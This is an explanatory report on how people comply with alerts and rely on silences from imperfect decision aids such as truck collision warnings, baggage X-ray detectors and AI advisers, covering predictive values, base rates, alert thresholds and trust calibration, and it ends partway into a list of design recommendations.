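# Trust, compliance and reliance: designing risky automated recommendations

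## What compliance, reliance and trust mean

A decision aid is a system that recommends what to do, or reports on the situation, while a person makes the final decision. Examples include collision warnings in trucks, threat detectors at airports, reminders in a clinic's software and AI advisers. At any moment, the aid either prompts the person to act (brake, open the bag, prescribe) or gives them grounds to hold back, through a "no" or silence. Both kinds of advice are sometimes wrong, and when a wrong decision has serious consequences, the designer has to choose whether to work on the aid's mix of errors, the trust people place in it, or how easily they can check it. Comparing those options requires a few terms and a little arithmetic, most of it from research on alarms.

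### Following an alert, following a silence

A forward collision warning, which alerts drivers to potential collisions, is one of the simplest decision aids. Zhao, Pipkorn and colleagues (2024) note in *Driver Behavior in Response to Forward Collision Warnings Considering Driving Context* that its effectiveness may vary with driving conditions and drivers' responses. The heavy trucks in *Using Naturalistic Data to Evaluate Heavy Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems Performance*, by Svenson, Grove and colleagues, carried a typical version. A radar on the front bumper tracked the road ahead, and an urgent tone sounded when the truck was roughly two to two and a half seconds from hitting the vehicle in front. An alert is a hit if the threat is real and a false alarm if there is no threat. Silence is a miss if there is a real threat and a correct rejection if there is none.

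Compliance means that the driver acts on the system's alert, and reliance means that the driver holds back because the system has stayed silent. A driver can do one without the other. After twenty false alarms, a driver may stop braking at the tone but still look away from the road while the system is quiet. A driver whose system once missed a stopped car may brake at every tone but never look away.

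The distinction between compliance and reliance goes back to a laboratory experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, whose results suggested that they are separate dimensions of trust in a warning system. Meyer (2004) built an analysis of warnings around this distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Some evidence from practice is consistent with it. *Defining and measuring physicians' responses to clinical reminders* (2009) analyzed data from a large reminder system for heart disease and found evidence that physicians complied with reminders, but none that they relied on the absence of one. Where the difference does not matter, "dependence" covers both and means following the aid whatever it indicates.

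Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their model, beliefs about the aid shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the aid, and the intention leads to behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automated controller and still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Lee and See therefore argue against defining trust as a behaviour. Workload and self-confidence also affect what people do, and a researcher who infers trust from behaviour cannot separate these causes. This objection applies to the original description of compliance and reliance as dimensions of trust. The two can still be treated as behaviours, but how much of either one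 trust explains remains an open question.

Readers from AI research will know "reliance" in a wider sense. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines it as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, whatever the recommendation is. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of industrial decision support, describes the usual measure as the rate at which users accept a model's suggestions, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) treats reliance as whether people act on advice. *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (2023) uses "compliance" in the same broad sense. From here on, this report uses "reliance" only in its narrow sense and calls the broad sense "dependence". The distinction matters because if a design change makes users follow alerts ten percentage points more often and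 silences ten points less often, a pooled figure can stay flat while the pattern of accidents changes greatly.

### How much an alert is worth

Schuler's (2024) dissertation on how people use alarms, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, works through a detector's record over 100 cases. A danger is present in 40 of them, and the detector alerts on 32 and misses 8. Nothing is wrong in the other 60, and the detector raises 24 false alarms and correctly stays silent 36 times. The base rate is the share of cases with a real danger, here 40%. The table gives the standard ratios for this record and, in the last column, for the same detector at a base rate of 1%.

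| Quantity | How to compute it | Base rate 40% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | hits ÷ (hits + misses) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False alarm rate | false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct rejections) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | hits ÷ (hits + false alarms) | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | correct rejections ÷ (correct rejections + misses) | 0.82 | 0.997 |
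| Overall accuracy | (hits + correct rejections) ÷ all cases | 0.68 | 0.60 |

(Accuracy in the 40% column is (32 + 36) ÷ 100. Schuler's printed sum has 24 in place of 36, though the result is correct.)

The hit rate and false alarm rate measure how often a detector raises an alarm when a threat is present and when it is absent. PPV and NPV measure how often the detector is right when it raises an alarm and when it stays silent. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017), a paper for managers of American defence and security programmes, assigns the first pair to developers and the second to operators. Developers testing a scanner know which bags contain a bomb, while operators know only whether the alarm has gone off and want to know how likely the scanner is to be right.

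The last column is easiest to follow with 10,000 cases, of which 100 are dangerous. The detector catches 80 of the 100 and misses 20, just as before in proportion. But there are now 9,900 safe cases, and a false alarm rate of 0.40 turns 3,960 of them into alerts. The 80 true alerts sit among 4,040, and PPV is about 0.02. Bayes' theorem puts the same thing in one line:

odds that an alert is right = (hit rate ÷ false alarm rate) × odds of danger beforehand

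For this detector the first factor is 2, so an alert doubles the odds of danger. Doubling 40:60 gives 4:3, a PPV of 0.57. Doubling 1:99 gives 2:99, a PPV of about 0.02. For half the alerts to be right at a 1% base rate, the first factor would have to be 99, which at the same hit rate requires a false alarm rate of about 0.008.

Better detectors have the same problem. Cazares's hypothetical cargo scanner catches 90% of threats with a false alarm rate of only 5%, but when about one item in a hundred is a threat, only 15% of its alarms are correct. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out that PPV is often low even for very sensitive detectors that require strong evidence before they warn. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) conclude in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that car collisions are so rare that only a small share of alarms will precede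 one.

The NPV of 0.997 is far less impressive than it looks, because an operator with no detector who assumed that every case was safe would be right 99% of the time. When this detector doesn't alert, the chance of danger falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 300, which is still useful. Overall accuracy is more misleading, since at a 1% base rate the detector's accuracy is only 0.60, compared with 0.99 for a device that never alerts.

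PPV also depends on which alerts count as correct, which on the road is partly a matter of judgement. Svenson and colleagues reviewed video and vehicle data for about 6,000 alerts and brake activations from trucks in ordinary commercial service. They classified each as urgent (the situation required immediate action), advisory (there was a possible threat but no need for an immediate response) or false (set off by something like a road sign or a vehicle in another lane). Of one manufacturer's impact alerts, 9% were urgent, 87% advisory and 4% false. The PPV of those alerts is 0.09 if only emergencies count and 0.96 if any real vehicle ahead counts. Drivers' views of the system may well depend on which standard they apply. The choice of standard matters less for stationary-object alerts, because 97% or 98% of them, depending on the manufacturer, were false. Overpasses and overhead signs were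 common triggers. The review covered only moments when the system had activated, so its data can be used to estimate PPV but not the hit rate or NPV, which would require finding threats that triggered no alert.

### Sensitivity and threshold

A detector's errors depend on its sensitivity and its threshold. Most detectors reduce their input to a score for how dangerous a case looks. Dangerous cases tend to score higher than safe ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart the groups are. Schuler gives its range as 0 (guessing) to about 5 (near perfection). The threshold is the score at which the detector alerts, and the statistic c describes its position. Positive values of c mean that the detector alerts only on strong evidence, and negative values mean that it alerts readily.

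Both numbers follow from the hit rate and false alarm rate. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, use the standard formulas to score human screeners, and the same formulas work for machines:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.8 becomes 0.84. The detector with 80% hits and 40% false alarms has a d′ of 1.09, which means it separates danger from safety rather poorly, and a c of −0.29, which means it leans towards alerting.

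A designer can change the threshold without changing the sensors. Suppose the designer of this detector, facing a 1% base rate, raises the threshold until the false alarm rate falls from 40% to 1%. If d′ stays the same and the scores are bell-shaped, PPV rises from 2% to about 10%. But the hit rate falls to about 11%, so the detector misses about nine dangers in ten. At the same sensitivity, fewer false alarms always mean more misses. Reducing both requires a higher d′, which takes better data or better algorithms. But at this base rate, even a much stronger detector, with a d′ of 3 and the threshold set to keep the hit rate at 80%, would be wrong in about two alerts out of three.

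### Misuse, disuse and calibration

Misuse is following an automated aid when it is wrong, and disuse is rejecting it when it is right. The terms come from a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley, which describes misuse as overreliance on automation and disuse as neglecting or underusing it. AI papers mostly use the terms overreliance and underreliance, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats the two pairs as equivalent.

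Misuse and disuse can each involve an alert or a silence. Braking hard for an overpass is misuse by compliance. A well-known case of misuse by reliance is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Lee and See recount that its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for about a day before it ran aground. Disuse by ignoring alerts can also be dangerous. Cazares cites press reports that somebody on a warship off Bahrain in 1987 had switched off an audible alarm because its beeping was a nuisance. The radar operator was looking away when the visual warning of an incoming Iraqi jet appeared, and the attack killed 37 sailors. The remaining combination, taking precautions although the aid is rightly silent, rarely makes the news. It takes time, and may take a lot if a screener opens every bag the machine has cleared.

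Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms, and many of those false alarms to designers who set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering the base rate. On their account, the crew member who silences the alarm is reacting to a design decision.

Both labels depend on hindsight, since someone who complies with a false alarm usually cannot know at the time that it is false. Whether compliance is sensible depends on the odds and the stakes. At a PPV of 0.02, about fifty alerts are false for each true one. Acting on every alert is still worthwhile if ignoring a real danger does more than about fifty times as much harm as responding needlessly, which is far more plausible for a bomb than for a lane marking. On a related point, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* measures the loss from following advice too often or too seldom separately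 from the loss from failing to tell one case from another.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the aid can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the aid's abilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. A single level of trust can hardly be right for an aid that watches for rare dangers. When 2% of alerts and 99.7% of silences are correct, a user with one overall opinion of the aid will misjudge at least one of them. Such a user's trust lacks specificity, Lee and See's term for the degree to which trust attaches to particular parts or functions of a system instead of to the whole.

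### Counting compliance and reliance

The simplest way to measure the two behaviours is to count agreements. Chavaillaz and colleagues had certified airport screeners and students search X-ray images for guns and knives, half of them with an aid that could flag a suspected target. For those with the aid, they computed:

compliance = "bag not OK" responses when the aid indicated a target ÷ all trials on which it indicated a target

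reliance = "bag OK" responses when the aid indicated no target ÷ all trials on which it indicated no target

These percentages are easy to collect but can mislead, because a person can agree with an aid without following it. Suppose the user of the 100-case detector never looks at it. This user spots 80% of dangers unaided, raises false alarms in 20% of safe cases, and makes errors unrelated to the detector's. The user will happen to act in about 30 of the 56 cases where the detector gives an alert, and hold back in about 30 of the 44 where it stays silent. The formulas would then give 54% compliance and 69% reliance.

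The worry is practical, because in the baggage data a high rate of agreement with the aid could be mistaken for heavy reliance on it. Students with the aid cleared 88% of the bags in which it indicated no target. The aid never missed a target, so all those bags were harmless. The average d′ and c of the students who worked without the aid imply that they cleared about 89% of harmless bags, so the comparison gives no sign of reliance.

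Researchers therefore need a baseline, such as a group or a block of trials without the aid, to measure how far the aid moves people from what they would have done anyway. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes one such measure, which applies the idea of a threshold to the human. Someone who takes an alert into account needs less evidence of their own before acting, and someone who takes silence into account needs more. The size of the first shift measures compliance and the size of the second measures reliance. Researchers can compare each with the best possible shift. In the 100-case example, the odds of danger are 40:60 before the detector responds, 32:24 after an alert and 8:36 after silence. A user who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore lower the threshold after an alert and raise it by more after silence.

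AI researchers more often ask people for an answer first, show the advice, and let them revise. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the usual formulas. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the system's answer. Suppose a user initially agrees with the system on 70 of 100 decisions, keeps those answers after seeing the advice, and switches to the system's answer on 10 of the other 30. The agreement fraction is 0.80 and the switch fraction is 0.33. Only the switch fraction measures how often the advice changed the user's mind.

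Two further ratios account for correctness. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's advice, among those where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their answer, among those where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured how well people told good AI advice from bad. Ten used this pair of ratios or close relatives, and another ten used an older scheme that considers only the advice and the final decision. It therefore counts a person as overreliant if they gave the same wrong answer before and after seeing wrong advice, even though the advice may have had no effect.

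Asking for a first answer before giving advice suits X-rays and loan files better than collision warnings, because a truck driver two seconds from a crash has no time to record an opinion before the tone sounds. The ratios also don't distinguish advice to act from advice to hold back, so measuring compliance and reliance requires computing each ratio twice, once for cases with an alert and once for cases without one.

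Designers who agree on these definitions can still disagree about where to put their effort. Some would focus on choosing which errors the aid makes, because false alarms and misses weaken different ways of following it. Others would focus on matching the user's trust to what the aid can do. Still others would make the underlying evidence quick to inspect and inspection a normal part of the job, so that users don't have to decide from an alert or its absence alone.

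## First view: choose which errors the aid makes

Meyer's analysis of warnings gives designers a reason to focus mainly on the alert threshold. A rational user's compliance depends only on the PPV, and reliance depends only on the NPV. The threshold sets both, so it shapes what users do as well as which errors the detector makes. Designers can also move it by changing a number in the software, which is easier than reaching thousands of drivers or nurses to change what they believe about an aid.

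### When following an alert pays

Suppose first that the user knows nothing except the aid's output. Let p be the probability of danger, given that the aid has alerted or stayed silent. C_miss is the cost of doing nothing about a real danger, and C_FA is the cost of acting when nothing is wrong. Acting then costs (1 − p) × C_FA on average, and holding back costs p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_FA is less than p × C_miss, which rearranges to:

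act if p > C_FA ÷ (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a needless action, the cut-off is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The harm from each error is the difference in outcome between the wrong response and the right one in the same situation. In the quality-control task of *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, participants gained one point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one. A needless rejection therefore left them 2 points worse off than the correct decision, and a miss left them 3 points worse off, so rejecting an item was the better choice once the chance of a defect exceeded 2/5.

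After an alert, p is the PPV, and after a silence it is 1 − NPV. A user who applies the rule complies if the PPV is above the cut-off and relies if 1 − NPV is below it. Each decision therefore depends on only one of the two predictive values.

Most users also have evidence of their own, since a driver can see the road and a screener can see the image. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, set out the rule for this case. The user should act when the evidence is at least β times as likely under danger as under safety, where:

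β = (C_FA ÷ C_miss) × (1 − p) ÷ p

Again, p is the PPV after an alert and 1 − NPV after a silence. In their example, the person and the aid are equally sensitive (d′ = 1), the aid leans slightly towards alerting, and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. Without the aid, the person should act if the evidence is at least half as likely under danger as under safety. This threshold falls to about a quarter after an alert and rises to about 1.4 after a silence. Such a person will reject some alerts and act during some silences, and both can be rational. The PPV still determines how much an alert should change the threshold, and the NPV determines how much a silence should.

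A lower threshold raises the NPV but lowers the PPV. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), designers usually accept that trade because they assume that misses are worse than false alarms. In some systems that warn air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft, well over half the alarms may be false. Wickens and Colcombe also cite an analysis by Sorkin and Woods (1985), in which a person and an aid together outperform the person alone only when the aid's false alarm rate is fairly low.

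### Two thresholds compared

An example shows how the usual choice can go wrong. A detector with a d′ of 2 checks 1,000 cases, of which 50 are real dangers. A miss counts as a loss of 20 and a needless action as a loss of 1. The designer chooses between a low threshold (c = −0.5) and a high one (c = 0.5).

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 46.7 | 34.6 |
| Misses | 3.3 | 15.4 |
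| False alarms | 293 | 63.5 |
| PPV | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| NPV | 0.995 | 0.983 |
| Cost if users follow everything | 360 | 372 |
| Cost if users comply with 50% of alerts (low) or 80% (high) | 680 | 498 |

If users always follow the aid, the low threshold costs about 67 for misses and 293 for false alarms, or 360 in all. The high threshold costs about 309 and 63.5, or 372, so the low threshold is slightly better. By the rule above, users should always follow the aid under either setting, because both PPVs are well above 4.8% and the chance of danger when the aid is silent is well below it (0.5% and 1.7%). The aid is also worth having, because the lowest-cost policy without it would be to act in all 1,000 cases, at a cost of 950.

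Now suppose that users comply with only half the alerts under the low threshold, because so many are false, but with 80% under the high one. With the low threshold, they act on about 23 of the 50 dangers. Missing the other 27 or so costs 533, and 147 needless actions bring the total cost to 680. With the high threshold, they act on about 28 dangers and the total cost is 498, so the low threshold is worse for the detector and user together, even though it is better for the detector alone.

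The compliance rates of 50% and 80% are illustrative, not measured. The calculation also assumes that users have no evidence of their own, so they ignore true and false alerts at the same rate. Users who could check for themselves would mostly ignore false alerts and lose less.

A much smaller gap in compliance than 50% against 80% would give the same result. If users comply with a share q of the alerts, the cost is about 1,000 − 640q under the low threshold and 1,000 − 628q under the high one, so 51% compliance under the high threshold matches 50% under the low one. When two settings have such similar costs at equal compliance, almost any difference in compliance can determine which has the lower cost.

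A designer can also choose a setting in between. For users who follow everything, the best threshold in this example lies almost exactly halfway and costs about 309. If compliance rises as false alarms become rarer, the best threshold for the team is higher. How much higher depends on how steeply compliance rises, which the designer can learn only from data on users.

### Cry wolf and probability matching

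The assumed drop in compliance caused by false alarms is called the "cry wolf" effect. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) describes a mild form, in which people respond to alerts more slowly, and an extreme form, in which they ignore alerts entirely. For a user with no other evidence, ignoring alerts is a mistake only when the PPV is above the cut-off, as it is in the worked example.

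Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment in which participants received recommendations to salt roads against ice. At the level of false alarms that the researchers treated as normative, 29 of 45 recommendations were false. With nine more false alarms, participants trusted the warnings less and made decisions that earned them less virtual money. But adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved compliance and decisions more than reducing false alarms did. This counts against the view that the threshold is the main thing to adjust, because adding the probability helped more without changing the threshold.

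Probability matching is a more specific pattern, in which people follow alerts about as often as the alerts are right. If 70% of alerts are right, they follow 70% of them. This gives worse results than a consistent rule, such as following every alert. Suppose that both kinds of error are equally harmful and the user has no other evidence. Someone who follows every alert is right 70% of the time. Someone who matches is right 58% of the time, either by following a true alert (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%) or by ignoring a false one (0.3 × 0.3 = 9%). Because the user cannot tell which alerts are false, 70% of the ignored alerts are also true.

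The same reasoning holds when the costs differ. Matching is a mixture of always complying and never complying, so its expected cost lies between theirs. In the two-threshold example, never complying costs 1,000. Users who match would comply with 14% of alerts under the low threshold, at a cost of about 912, and 35% under the high one, at a cost of about 779. Both costs are more than double the cost of always complying. If a designer expects users to match, the case for a higher PPV is even stronger here than with the 50% and 80% figures.

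A compliance rate close to the PPV doesn't prove that people are matching, because a user who checked every alert and always judged correctly would also comply with exactly the share of alerts that are right. To tell these two behaviors apart, researchers need to know which alerts people ignored.

The tendency to adjust too little is better documented. Meyer and Kuchar review decades of studies in which people changed how much evidence they required when the base rate or the payoffs changed, but not by enough. One is Healy and Kubovy's early experiment on probability matching. People also adjust too little when they use decision aids. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students partly adjusted to how informative a warning was, but kept responding to worthless warnings until the end of the experiment. They found a worthless warning especially hard to ignore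 when the display combined it with the information they were judging.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* measures the opposite error, giving a good aid too little weight. Sixty students judged whether rectangles came from a "long" or a "short" group, standing for defective and intact items. For half of them, the groups overlapped so much that their own d′ was only about 1. When these students worked with an aid that had a d′ of 2.3, a PPV of 82% and an NPV of 91%, the optimal gap between their cut-offs after a red light and after a green one was 3.9, but their average gap was 2.0. Together, student and aid reached a d′ of 2.0, so the aid would have done better alone. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) describes the general pattern similarly, with people depending more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement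 warrants.

Such losses matter because combining a person with an aid often brings little gain. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that a person and an aid that each have a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 together if the person weighs the aid's output perfectly. If the aid has a d′ of 2 and the person 1, they can reach at most about 2.06, and a small weighting error is enough to eliminate that gain of about 0.06 over the aid alone.

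Users respond to how informative an aid is, as Meyer's analysis requires. But a designer who chooses a threshold by assuming that users will respond ideally to the PPV will probably misjudge how much they respond.

### Early support from simulated drones

The best-known early test is Dixon and Wickens (2006), *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*. They ran two experiments with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. Each participant steered a simulated drone through a mission, searched for targets and watched the gauges for system failures. An aid sounded an alert when it detected a failure, correctly or not.

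With unreliable aids, false alarms were associated with worse handling of system failures, and misses with worse performance on the other tasks. The analysis predicts this pattern, because pilots who doubt the alerts respond badly to them, while pilots who don't trust the aid to catch every failure keep looking at the gauges and neglect their other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance are relatively independent of each other.

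A companion experiment measured where pilots looked. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, divided 39 student pilots into four groups. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were about 60% reliable. One of the imperfect aids produced three false alarms and one miss over ten system failures, and the other produced one false alarm and three misses.

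When an alert sounded during demanding work, pilots with the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges after 4 seconds on average, about as fast as those with the perfect aid. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds. Pilots without any aid took 19 seconds from the start of a failure, so the false alarms had removed most of the benefit of having an alert. During quiet periods, pilots with the miss-prone aid spent 19% of their viewing time on the gauges, more than pilots with no aid (13%) or the perfect aid (6%), even though the aid was supposed to do this monitoring for them.

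Under high workload, pilots detected 92% of failures with no aid, but only 58% with the miss-prone aid and 42% with the false-alarm-prone one. By the counts above, the PPV was about 0.88 for the miss-prone aid and 0.75 for the false-alarm-prone one, a modest difference for such a large change in response. The researchers had told pilots which kind of error to expect, which may have added to the effect. The groups were small, and each pilot saw only a few errors.

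Later work suggests that compliance and reliance are not fully independent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley called the drone data only partly consistent with independence, and *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) found that reliance also depended on the PPV. If false alarms weaken reliance as well as compliance, a low threshold is worse than Meyer's analysis implies.

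Some evidence also favours low thresholds. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a cursor on target, a stand-in for flying, while a traffic display warned of possible collisions. In one experiment, the alert made ten misses and ten false alarms in 80 encounters. In the other, it made four misses and sixteen false alarms. Pilots responded more slowly to the alert with more false alarms, consistent with the cry wolf effect, but they identified conflicts more accurately and did better at the tracking task. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that the harm from the miss-prone setting can justify a higher false alarm rate.

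Two features of that study make the result less surprising. Pilots could see the traffic for themselves, and a slower response gave them more time to judge it. Conflicts were also very common (46 of the 80 encounters), so quadrupling the ratio of false alarms to misses lowered the PPV only from 0.78 to 0.72, while the NPV rose from 0.71 to 0.82. At one conflict per hundred aircraft, the same detector settings would give PPVs of about 0.026 and 0.019, and the study doesn't show whether pilots would tolerate either.

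### The 70% break-even figure

A designer might simply ask how accurate an aid has to be before it is worth installing. The usual answer is about 70%, from a 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon. It used 35 comparisons of aided and unaided performance from 20 studies (16 by the count in *Separation Management*, a 2012 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues). Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison by whether the aid made performance significantly better, significantly worse or neither, and fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's overall accuracy, or reliability. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%. Below that point, people tended to do worse with the aid than without it.

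Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter methods. They dropped studies that lacked a proper comparison, added three others, and used the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. Their 34 comparisons from 12 studies gave a break-even point of 65%, but the interval, 39% to 72%, is too wide to confirm the earlier estimate. Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how much aids helped.

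More troubling, only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and one was the drone study by Dixon and Wickens. Without those two, there would be no break-even point to calculate. The 70% figure therefore rests partly on the drone findings and can't count as independent support for them.

Researchers have nevertheless kept citing the number, though the exact value varies. Wickens and Colcombe put it at around 75%, and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, cite a range of 70–75%. In their first experiment, 36 students sorted shapes with no aid, with an aid that was right 82% of the time, and with one that was right 50% of the time. Compared with having no aid, students gave correct answers more slowly with the 50% aid and no faster with the 82% aid. That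 fits a break-even point above 50%, but the experiment tested too few levels of reliability to locate it.

Even a precise break-even figure would be of limited use for choosing a threshold. In the two-threshold example, overall accuracy is about 70% at the low setting and 92% at the high one, yet the costs are nearly equal if users always follow the aid. Accuracy also depends on how many non-events are counted as correct silences. Rein and colleagues assessed a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft. Its accuracy was above the 65% mark when they counted every correct silence and below it when they counted none.

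In the same analysis, Rein and colleagues found no statistically reliable relationship between an aid's PPV and how much it helped, which is a problem for the view that designers should concentrate on the mix of errors. The data were thin and the tasks very mixed, so this is weak evidence that PPV doesn't matter and better evidence that its effect varies from task to task. In a visual search experiment by St. John and Manes (2002), only 23% of the aid's alerts were right, but people still did much better with it than without it. Checking a false alert probably took very little time or effort, since it only meant looking at a spot on a screen.

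## Second view: match the user's trust to the aid's ability

Users act on what they believe about an aid, which may be wrong, so two aids with the same PPV can get very different responses. Lee and See cite work by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller (1995) in which people responded more slowly to warnings when some were false. Gossip that false alarms were rarer than they were counteracted the slowdown. The gossip didn't change the error rate, so the threshold can't explain the difference.

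Lee and See conclude that designers should help people form trust that fits what the aid can do. Hoff and Bashir (2015) take a similar position in *Trust in Automation: Integrating Empirical Evidence on Factors That Influence Trust*, a systematic review of 127 studies.

### Why users need trust at all

A baggage screener with a few seconds per bag can't reconstruct how the software scored the image, and a truck driver can't inspect a radar. Lee and See argue that trust takes the place of supervision when direct observation is impractical, and that it gives people a quick way to choose under uncertainty. They limit the claim to such conditions. Trust should matter most when an aid is complex and imperfect, and when no procedure covers the situation.

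Trust and use affect each other. An operator who distrusts an automatic controller switches to manual, sees little of how the controller performs, and so has no reason to trust it more. An operator with slightly higher initial trust uses the controller, sees it succeed and trusts it more. This problem is less severe for an aid that only gives information, because users can compare its alerts with the evidence even when they don't act on them, unless they have switched the alerts off.

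A simple count of errors doesn't predict how much trust an aid will lose. According to Lee and See, a small fault with unpredictable results can lower trust more than a large, constant one, and people will use faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. Poor reliability early on also depresses trust after the automation improves. Time-series analyses by Lee and Moray suggest that a fault has its largest effect at once, and that the effect then fades exponentially:

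effect after time t = initial effect × e^(−t/τ)

The constant τ describes how slowly the person's trust adjusts. The time-series equation accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' use of the automation. Estimates of the reliability below which trust drops sharply range from 60% to 90%, depending on the system. This variation is another reason to doubt that a single figure such as 70% could be a general standard.

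### Where trust comes from

Lee and See describe performance, process and purpose as three bases of trust. Performance is what the aid does, including its record so far. Process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers built it. For a collision warning, performance includes the share of alerts that were real. Process includes the fact that the radar can mistake an overhead sign for a stopped vehicle, and purpose includes the kind of crash the designers meant it to prevent.

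Understanding how an aid works can help users judge individual alerts in a way that its overall track record can't. A driver who knows only that most stationary-object alerts are false may discount all of them. A driver who also knows that overhead signs set them off can discount an alert under a sign and still brake when no sign is in view.

New users have not yet seen how well the aid performs. In a study by Muir and Moray, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for started with high trust in its purpose. Trust that rests on one basis tends to be fragile, and the first bad error may shock a user who has only read about the aid.

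Hoff and Bashir instead divide trust by what makes it vary. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which differs with traits such as personality and age. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload and how risky the decision is. Learned trust comes from what people already know about a system and their experience using it. Pak and colleagues (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, call this the most detailed of several frameworks for how trust might depend on the domain in which people use a technology.

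Designers have the most influence over learned trust. They can do little about a person's disposition to trust, and choosing sceptical staff might not help. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do, an explanation Lee and See think deserves more research.

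### What calibration requires

A user's trust should match the aid's ability in each situation, not just on average. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time by day and 65% at night, with equally many cases in each period, and the user alone is right 80% of the time in both. A user who believes the aid is right 80% of the time is calibrated on average, but has no reason to prefer the aid to their own judgement or the other way round, and will be right 80% of the time by always following either one. A user who knows how the aid's accuracy varies can follow the aid by day and their own judgement at night, and be right 87.5% of the time.

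The first user lacks temporal specificity, Lee and See's term for trust that follows changes in capability over time and between situations. They use "resolution" for how much trust differs when capability differs. Someone who gives a 60% reliable aid a trust rating of 75 out of 100, and a 95% reliable aid a rating of 80, has poor resolution. A user also needs functional specificity, which is trust in particular parts of a system, to judge alerts and silences separately.

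Some evidence suggests that people can match their trust to an aid's ability. In several studies that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller didn't reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. They also cite Masalonis (2000), who describes how training made air traffic controllers' trust more appropriate when a decision aid's reliability varied with the situation.

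However, researchers don't agree on what counts as success. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found no single definition of appropriate trust. Some researchers link it to a match between perceived and actual performance, and others to a match between the human's trustworthiness and the system's. Wischnewski and colleagues (2023), in a survey of calibration research, compare the system's perceived and actual trustworthiness. Mehrotra and colleagues also point to confusion between appropriate trust, an attitude, and appropriate use, a behaviour.

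A design can appear to work under one definition of calibration but not another. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped users calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. The information therefore improved calibration if the term means a match between attitude and capability, but did much less if it means a match between use and reliability, which is how the 1994 study defined it.

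### Raising trust and making it fit

Lee and See's first recommendation is to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". The two are easy to confuse because many ways of increasing trust have nothing to do with what a system can do. People trust a website more when it has cool colours and a balanced layout. In one study Lee and See cite, pilots were more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. Greater trust can also come with less attention to the surroundings. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a negative correlation between trust and situational awareness when people worked with an automated vehicle.

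The design tools that follow from this view give users information about the aid's abilities:

- Show the aid's past performance, broken down by situation if its reliability varies. For a detector of rare dangers, this means separate figures for alerts and silences.
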